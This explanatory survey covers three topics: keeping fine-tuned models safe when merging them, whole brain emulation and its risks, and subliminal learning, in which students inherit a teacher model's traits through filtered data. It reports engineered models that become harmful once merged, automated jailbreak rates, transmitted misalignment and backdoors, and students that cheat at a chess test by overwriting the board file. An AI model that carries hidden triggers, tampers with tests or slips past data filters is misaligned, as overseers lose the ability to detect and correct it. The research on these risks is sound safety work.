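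The merged models were almost exactly as safe as Meta's own version, and merging took three or four minutes on one processor. Additional safety training with LoRA helped much less, raising the medical model's safety on the red-team prompts to only 45.8%. As the two-weight example would suggest, scaling factors below 1 gave worse results, since they weaken the alignment vector along with everything else.

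Some scores fell even though the averages stayed stable. Thakkar and colleagues found that the financial model's score on questions about company reports fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, while its score on judging the tone of financial news rose from 65.6% to 74.3%. A Qwen model specialising in mathematics lost both safety and mathematical skill when they merged it with its aligned sibling. The method requires a well-aligned model with the same base. Both safety tests used fixed prompts, so the scores do not show how well the merged models would resist an attacker who adapts.

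*BYOL* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models trained in languages with little available text, such as Chichewa. Merging these models with Google's Gemma-3 brought their bias and toxicity scores close to Gemma's, whereas the unmerged models did worst. All three tests were in English, though, so they don't show how safely the models behave in the languages they were made for.

Ma and colleagues tried a more selective repair. They compared a base model with its uncensored version to find the directions in which removing the refusals had moved the weights. Before merging, they deleted the part of each task vector that lay along those directions. Their base models were already aligned, so they added no separate safety vector. In the two-weight example, this is like taking the safety-trained model, (1.4, 1.0), as the base and adding half of the medical vector. An ordinary merge gives (1.25,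 1.25) and loses 0.15 of the 0.4 safety change. If refusals depend only on the first weight, the repair deletes the −0.3 from the medical vector, and the merge becomes (1.4, 1.25), which keeps the whole safety change.

The repair worked well on merges of Qwen with the uncensored model. The share of plain harmful requests they answered fell from 46% to 18%, close to Qwen's own rate, and their mathematical ability did not change. On Mistral, the repair brought the rate for plain requests back to the original 48%, but an automated attack still succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 68% without the repair.

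The check also missed a different kind of unsafe model, one that had lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. When Ma and colleagues merged this model with Qwen, the share of plain harmful requests answered rose from 20% to 47%. Almost none of the model's task vector lay along the directions they had identified, so the repair lowered the rate only to 45%. Passing this check therefore does not show that a model is safe to merge.

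### Testing the merge itself

Someone can even design models so that the danger appears only after they are merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that gave harmful answers to 3–29% of requests separately, but to 71.9–85.4% once merged. Merges of the unaltered originals gave harmful answers to 1.9–24.0%. Testing the separate models for safety therefore does not replace testing the merged one.

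The test also has to use the final scaling factors. Hammoud and colleagues' merges of Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM gave safe answers 79.8% or 96.0% of the time, depending on how the search had set those factors, so a good result for one merge is weak evidence about another made from the same files. Testers should include deliberate attacks as well as plain requests, and run the same attacks on the base model. If the base model fails too, combining its descendants differently is unlikely to fix the problem.

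## Simulating a brain from its structure

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain, build a software model of its parts and connections, and run the model so that it behaves as the brain did. The term comes from computing. A programmer who knows how an old games console carries out each instruction can write an emulator that runs its games, without knowing how any of the games work. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies similar reasoning to brains. Someone copying a brain would need a database of its parts and the rules by which they change from moment to moment, but would not need to know how the parts produce thought.

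Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a brain in state *x* receives input *I*, moves to a new state *f*(*I*, *x*) and produces an output *g*(*x*). A simulation only has to give the same outputs, while an emulation must also have the same *f*, although it may store the state in a different form. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

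The argument depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a simpler rule can summarise how small-scale events affect the larger scale. Computers have this property, so an emulator can track bits and ignore electric currents. If brains lack it, as turbulent fluids do, no model coarser than individual molecules would be an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that the work requires some understanding of function, because researchers have to recognise which data matter and test the result.

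### From tissue to a running model

An emulation project would go through six steps:

1. Technicians treat a dead brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place.
2. They cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct the software's mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
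4. Modellers assign equations and numerical values to every neuron and synapse.
5. A computer updates all the neurons in small steps of time.
6. Engineers connect the model to a body, real or simulated, that supplies its senses and carries out its commands.

The fourth step is the hardest to do from a scan alone. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which determines how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires.

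Modellers must also choose a level of detail. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven, from abstract modules of thought (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). Finer levels generally require less understanding but far more computing power. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most experts chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 represents each neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. Level 5 adds voltages and ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of a cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals. Two participants thought an emulation might at first need details of protein complexes, at levels 8 and 9. Zanichelli and colleagues still described the right level as an open question in 2025.

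### What the worm's wiring left out

The worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, is the oldest test case. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. Almost 40 years later, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models reproduced only a few of the worm's behaviours. A modeller who starts from the wiring map lacks several things:

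- The strength, timing and sign of each synapse. The sign is whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Even if only the signs of ten connections are unknown, the same map is compatible with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different circuits.
- The electrical properties of the neurons. Many of them use graded voltages rather than spikes, and researchers have measured few of them directly. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, had to estimate many ion-channel values from other species.
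- Signals that travel outside the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, chemicals that can change how distant neurons behave. No simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed included them.
- Differences between individuals. The 1986 map combined several worms, and as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured how well the signals between neurons can be predicted from their wiring. They activated neurons with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from these predictions because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

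BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, fills some of these gaps by fitting. It contains 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel. Its developers checked five neurons against direct measurements and gave the others values based on their functional group. They then adjusted the connections until the model's activity resembled recorded activity. In a simulated body with 96 muscles, the model zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real worm does. But many settings can fit the same recordings, so fitting reintroduces the problem of underspecification.

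The worm shows that a wiring map contains much less than the database Sandberg and Bostrom's argument requires. It does not refute their argument, since they noted in 2008 that the worm's electrical measurements were missing.

### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

Wiring has turned out to be more informative in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron has a voltage *v*, in millivolts, and an input *g*, which change over time *t*, in milliseconds, as follows:

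d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5

Without input, the voltage returns to −52. When a connected neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 for each synapse between the two if that neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Solving the equations shows that one excitatory spike raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the increase in *g*, so a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at once.

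The value 0.275 was the only free parameter. The other electrical values came from earlier research, and software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. The model treats all neurons alike, whatever their shape, and none fires unless stimulated.

Shiu and colleagues mainly tested the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model at 100 spikes per second always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron activated in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. They also compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies.

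| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to respond to sugar do so in the model? | 10 of 10 |
| Does activating each of these ten extend the proboscis? | 8 of 10 |
| Does activating each of 106 cell types extend it? | 101 of 106 |
| Does silencing each of 11 cell types weaken the response to water? | 9 of 11 |

Across all tests, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. The test of 106 cell types inflates this figure, because only 14 of them caused the proboscis to extend, and answering "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. Without that test, accuracy was 84%. The model nevertheless found ten of the 14, with one false alarm. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this.

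Some of the model's errors have likely explanations. One cell type extends the proboscis in real flies, probably by inhibiting a second type that suppresses this response. In the model, the second type is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type appears to work through neuropeptides, which the model omits. It also omits gap junctions, learning and internal states such as hunger.

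Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead set the missing values by training a network on a task. They connected 64 types of visual neuron as in the fly and left 734 values free, such as the strength of connections between types. They trained the network to detect motion in videos, without showing it recordings from real neurons. According to Michigan Public (2024), they wanted the motion detector that works like the fly's rather than the best possible one. The trained network's activity matched recordings from dozens of earlier experiments. However, the method works only if researchers know what a circuit does, so it requires some of the functional understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

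### Learning a brain's responses from recordings

In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a "digital twin" of mouse visual cortex based on neural activity rather than wiring. They trained an artificial network on recordings from mice watching videos until it could predict how each neuron would respond. The network also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from its training, including noise patterns and moving dots, and needed little new data to adapt to another mouse. This is closer to distillation than to emulation, with the mouse's brain as the teacher. The twin's internal features also helped to predict the anatomical types of the neurons it modelled, so such a copy can contain some information about structure without reproducing it.

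Learning from recordings also has limits. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks trained on activity from 284 worms that could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimate that extending this to roughly two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest system that combines Shiu and colleagues' brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to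 the body. Engineers chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The video shows activity in the visual system, but this activity has little influence on the fly's behaviour.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video. In a related experiment, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. After the team trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, the fly walked. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory works on fly models, thinks a random network might work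 as well. Philip Shiu, who leads engineering at Eon, agreed that the system is not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Shiu's original brain model passed a test of this kind, because it mostly stopped working when the researchers shuffled its connection strengths. Eon has not published such a test for the embodied fly, so its video provides almost no evidence about the brain model beyond the 2024 experiments.

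A better map followed in September. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, with about 166,700 neurons. The work took ten years and included 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new map supplies nerve cord wiring that Eon's model lacked and had replaced with controllers. Hobbyists soon connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration appeared to play a rhythm game, but its maker said it had learned a single track and did not work on others.

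### The distance to a human brain

Researchers can map a brain's structure much more completely than they can record its activity. By late 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

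The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking the traces. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. If this holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would be hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue so far covers one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain.

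Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven leading AI processors could provide. An emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

### Would an emulated person be safe?

Supporters argue that an emulation of a person would keep that person's values without anyone having to write them down. Models trained to imitate people have the same appeal, but they can fail in situations where there are few recorded actions to learn from. An emulation reproduces the causes of a person's actions, so it should also respond as the person would in unfamiliar situations. People could use copies of someone they trust to do difficult work, including research on AI safety. *Will whole brain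 emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes this hope as scaling up "trusted human cognition during a critical period".

The argument is sound for a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person, but no emulation would follow the original exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, in which a model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. To count as a copy of an individual, an emulation only has to resemble the original brain's activity more than any other brain's and keep most of the person's memories and skills. An emulation whose conscience had changed could still meet this criterion. Frontal lobe injuries sometimes cause such a change in living people, who keep their memories and much of their ability but lose their restraint.

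Small errors do less damage when they are independent. If each of 10,000 synapses has a random error of 10%, the error in their average is only about 0.1%, because most of the errors cancel. If the same flaw makes all of them 10% too strong, the average is also 10% too strong. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that brains should tolerate imperfect copying, since artificial networks survive added noise and the removal of many weights. Another replied that a missing chemical pathway would affect the whole model in the same way, and might matter only in situations that use the pathway. This second reader gave the example of LSD, which drastically changes a person's thinking at perhaps ten molecules per synapse. The first reader answered that LSD also visibly affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could catch many such errors with cheap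 tests.

No experiment has shown whether an imperfect emulation would lose its abilities or its values first. If abilities go first, a bad copy will be obviously broken, but if values go first, it could be capable and persuasive without being trustworthy, and ordinary conversation might not reveal the change. A useful first step, suggested by Sandberg and Bostrom, would be to train an insect before scanning it and then check whether the emulation has kept the training.

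An accurate emulation could still be dangerous. One running 1,000 times faster than a brain would live through a year in under nine hours, leaving other people little time to notice a problem. Its owner could also edit it, restore it to an earlier state or make thousands of copies. In a 2010 paper, Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copies that share the same values and accept deletion for the good of the group. The emulations that became common might then differ greatly from the average person, even if every scan was accurate.

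Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. The first emulations would then be more numerous, presumably because many scans would be ready when the method first worked. They also expect much more danger if attackers can easily steal computing time. Developing emulation while computers are still slow looks harder now, because computers are improving faster than the data needed to build an emulation. The first human emulation might therefore be able to run at high speed almost immediately.

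Partial success poses another risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that emulation research could first produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any person's values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar argument about partial emulations. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg doubted that emulation research would help AI developers much, because copying a brain need not reveal its algorithms. Their argument is strongest if emulation needs little understanding. The fly research only partly supports it, because Lappalainen and colleagues had to know what their circuit does.

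Timing weakens the case for emulation as an alternative to designed AI. Saad (2025) points out that detailed human emulation may take decades, and that progress towards it is modest compared with progress in AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented a more limited hope that she had developed with Shulman. They did not expect a world of emulations to be stable, but thought that emulations might help people build safe AI, which would still require emulations to arrive first.

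### Harm to the copy

An emulation might also be able to suffer. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg called Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal" and said the company takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences. Mineault flatly denies that the virtual fly brains are conscious. Their simplicity makes his view more plausible, but the disagreement will be harder to settle for detailed models of mammals.

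Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would need a similar justification if done on an emulated mouse. This matters most during development. Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to find the right level of detail partly by trial and error, building emulations and comparing them with the original. If emulations can have experiences, some of the failed attempts could be confused or in pain, and a badly flawed one might be unable to show it.

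## Checking for traits passed between models with a common ancestor

Subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from unrelated data, occurs mainly when both models come from the same base model. This is often the case when a developer trains one version of a model on another version's output. Developers usually try to keep a teacher's flaws out of a student by removing the examples that show them, but this doesn't prevent subliminal learning because no single example shows the flaw.

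Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### Number sequences from an owl-loving teacher

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love owls, which makes it the teacher. A typical instruction, here for cats, begins: "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
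2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the instruction. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

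Cloud and colleagues compared the owl-loving teacher's student with the original model and with a second student, trained on numbers that the original model wrote without instruction. The second comparison rules out that training on numbers alone changes the answers. Only the owl-loving teacher's student showed a clearly stronger preference for owls. The effect also appeared with several other animals and with trees.

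Later experiments show how large the effect can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on 10,000 number sequences from a wolf-loving teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a newer Qwen model trained on 100,000 sequences from a cat-loving teacher named cats 42% of the time when asked which animal it loved, compared with 8% before training.

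Misalignment can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students became more likely to give harmful answers after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers. The researchers had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American. In a more realistic version, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but the student still became misaligned. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning of animal preferences in eight further kinds of training task.

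The filter might have missed some subtle reference to owls or to harm. Cloud and colleagues therefore had language models search the data for hidden traits, and read many examples themselves, but neither check reliably found anything. Changing the base model gave stronger evidence that the filter had not missed such references. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls, other capable models should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. Some traits can also pass between model families through ordinary text.

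The student may acquire the teacher's topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named cats as an animal they loved 39% of the time, almost as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students hardly ever named cats, while the third named them 60% of the time. With other traits, students acquired more of the attitude. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time if their teacher loved crimson and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it.

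### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to any neural network. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights after a small amount of extra training. For the inputs used in imitation, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives, which gives the effect of a slight change in each weight on each output. The argument takes three steps:

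1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's initial outputs by about *J*Δ.
2. The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two sets of outputs. Its first step changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
3. The product of this step with the teacher's own change is ηΔᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher. This holds for any inputs, which is why imitation on unrelated data can transmit a trait. If the teacher changed by one small training step on some loss, the student's step does not raise that loss either, because Δ points in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

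Suppose a model has two weights and, on an unrelated input, its output is their sum. The teacher's extra training changed the weights by +0.3 and −0.1, so its output rose by 0.2. The student still has the original weights, and its only training signal is that its output is 0.2 too low. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, one training step raises both of its weights by 0.1. This moves the second weight away from the teacher's, but the distance between the student's weights and the teacher's still falls from 0.32 to 0.28. If the teacher's weights had changed by +0.2 and −0.2, its output would have stayed the same and the student's weights would not have changed.

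The proof requires the two models to share a starting point. If the student has a different base model, most of the gap between the two models' outputs comes from their other differences, not from Δ. The student's weights also play different roles from the teacher's, which is why averaging the weights of unrelated models fails. There is then no particular reason for closing the gap to move the student's weights in the direction of Δ.

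The theorem has important limits. It covers one small step by each model, while real training takes thousands. It assumes the student matches the teacher's complete outputs, but in the number experiments the student sees only sampled text, which adds noise. Filtering also changes the data in a way the proof does not cover. Finally, ‖*J*Δ‖² can be zero or very close to it.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to the last of these, having expected a student trained on unrelated outputs to move almost at right angles to the teacher's trait, which the theorem does not rule out. A member of the research team agreed that the theorem is fairly limited and said they would not have predicted the team's results from it alone. But the researcher still found it informative that imitation cannot push a student away from its teacher, and pointed out that two leading AI models of the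 time had said it could. The proof also contains a formula for the amount of transfer, which can be calculated for a particular model and dataset. The objection is fair but limited. The theorem explains why the direction of the effect is not a coincidence, but only experiments can show whether the effect is large.

### Learning to read digits from random noise

The cleanest test uses a small image classifier. In their 2015 distillation paper, Hinton and colleagues found that a student could learn to recognise the digit 3 without seeing one, by matching its teacher's scores on other digits. Cloud and colleagues removed both the digit images and the digit scores from the student's training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated Cloud and colleagues' experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

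Ten of the network's 13 outputs are scores for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 labelled images. Its three spare outputs were not trained directly, but they changed anyway because they depend on the same earlier layers as the digit scores. The student started from the same weights as the teacher. It learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It then recognised 55.3% of real handwritten digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

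Kitkana and Arora used this set-up to test whether the theorem's logic holds over many steps. At each step they compared the student's change with the change that would most have improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in broadly the same direction in 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers removed this shared component from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the teacher's spare outputs as well as before. A component too small to notice in any one step had therefore produced the whole effect. The experiment also shows that success at the imitation task does not indicate whether a trait was passed on too.

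*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why three meaningless outputs and random noise are enough. It shows that, for a single step, the change in the student's digit scores is roughly proportional to *MM*ᵀ*g*, where *g* is the change in the scores that would most reduce the teacher's error on a given digit image. The matrix *M* measures how training a spare output on a noise image changes the digit scores. This training can affect those scores only through the shared layers. Multiplying by *MM*ᵀ can shrink *g* or turn it by up to 90 degrees, but cannot reverse it.

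The formula also predicts that more spare outputs will carry more of the teacher's ability, because with three, each noise image can pass on at most three independent directions of change. It predicts that noise will work better than structured images too, because noise activates the shared layers in every direction, while structured images may activate only parts that have little to do with digits. Li and colleagues confirmed both predictions in experiments. The guarantee weakens over many steps, because the weights drift and other training examples interfere.

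### Where the signal is in language models

The theorem does not identify what in a list of numbers reflects a love of owls. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that some tokens become entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of "087". A language model computes scores for many thousands of tokens from a much smaller set of internal numbers, so it cannot adjust every score independently. An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl". Zur and colleagues found that putting "087" in a model's prompt can make it favour owls.

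Entanglement seems to be real but is not the main cause. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement contributes to the number-sequence effect but does not dominate it. The idea is also harder to test than it looks, because a "link" between an animal and a number could mean several things, and evidence for one does not establish the others. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four such meanings, including that the two become more likely together and that a temporary internal state controls the animal answer.

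Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens". A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would usually continue a list with the same digit. They would choose different digits at a few positions, and only those positions show which teacher wrote the text. When the researchers excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply also destroys the signal.

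### Steering vectors as the means of transfer

The signal is in the divergence tokens, but that doesn't explain how a student turns a few unusual digits into a general fondness for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give the most complete answer so far in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour in a consistent way. The researchers calculated the teacher's vector as the average change in activations when the model is told to love an animal, and the student's as the average change produced by fine-tuning. During training, the student's vector grew more similar in direction to the teacher's. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

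Four interventions tested whether these vectors cause the effect.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the original model, with no training | The model expresses the preference much more often |
| Undo the student's change along its vector | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Add the teacher's vector instead of giving the instruction, then train a student on the numbers | The student acquires the preference |
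| Give the instruction but remove the teacher's vector, then train a student on the numbers | The student acquires almost none of it |

On this account, a vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in a way peculiar to that model. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also makes it favour cats. A different base model would need a different vector to favour cats, and that vector would affect its numbers differently. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that adding a model's vector usually helped the model predict numbers from its own prompted version, but adding OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

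The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences that a vector could produce directly (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the original model's answers, and no student learned the preference. This may help explain failures elsewhere. For example, a member of the original team reported online that they could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth.

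The evidence is mixed. For Qwen, the vector does not fully reproduce or remove the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that students of steered teachers imitated a steering vector, while students of instructed teachers did not. It also found that random noise in the teacher's and student's weights increased the transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. This suggests that structure in the weights unrelated to the trait's meaning plays a role.

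### Training conditions that make or break the effect

In open models, the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Blank and colleagues found it in three model families when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also required an adaptive training method such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Under plain gradient descent, a small share of the weights had gradients so large that they swamped the faint signal along the teacher's vector. When the researchers froze that share and trained the rest at a uniform rate, the effect returned. Nief and colleagues got transfer from plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result.

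Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that tells a model what it is, and the size of the LoRA add-on, measured by its rank (the number of columns in the narrower of its two matrices). The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, compared with 8.9% before training.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2, % | Rank 8, % | Rank 32, % | Rank 128, % |
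|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An add-on that is too small or too large transmits little of the trait. A mismatched prompt hides the trait almost completely, reducing how often the same student names wolves from 97.9% to 0.9%. Much of the effect depends on what the student computes at tokens that appear in both training and testing, such as the name "Qwen". Switching off the add-on at that word alone left very little of the preference.

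Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA fits animal preferences in small open models but is too broad as a general description. The digit experiment trains every weight and still produces a strong effect. The most consistent results in the original work came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. Even a flaw that passes only through LoRA would affect many copies, because LoRA is very common.

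### Abilities and cheating

Animal preferences are simple traits that a one-line instruction can also produce. One early reader of the original paper guessed that subliminal learning could strengthen a tendency the student already had but could not teach it anything new. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested this guess in *Beyond Owls*.

They first created a tiny neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. Because the weights were random, no language model could have already learned the network's behavior. They then trained a Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples until it predicted the outputs with an *R*² of 0.92, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means always guessing the average. The teacher wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions, and a filter removed every digit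 and every word connected with the task.

A student trained to match the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position reached an *R*² of 0.38. The best straight-line formula, fitted directly to the real examples, reached 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's more complicated behaviour. A student that saw only the teacher's text scored 0.00, though it had learned to answer with four numbers in the right format every time, which the original model did 0.1% of the time. The results were weaker for two other random networks.

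The next task was counting how often a letter appears in a list of words, which the original model did correctly 27.3% of the time. The teacher, which was right 95.2% of the time, then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on the text of these answers, without the teacher's probabilities, rose to 59.8%. That was with LoRA restricted to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. With LoRA on all layers, the student reached 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different family, Nemotron, did not improve, although it could learn the task well from direct training.

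The third experiment tested cheating with ctfish, a chess test in which a model plays against a program so strong that it can win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. The researchers found a steering vector that made a Qwen model try to cheat in nearly every game, and used the steered model to generate 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on its probabilities for these numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9%. Students trained on numbers from the unsteered model, or from models steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%. Each student's figure comes from only 64 games, but all three students of the model steered to cheat tried to do so in at least half of theirs.

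A backdoor can partly transfer too, as a further experiment showed with a teacher that replies in French when a prompt contains a female name.

These results limit how much the steering-vector account can explain. Dubiński and colleagues trained steering vectors directly on the two skills, using the correct answers. This was a generous test because it checked whether any single vector in one layer could do what the student did.

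| Task | Student | Best steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, usual inputs (*R*²) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
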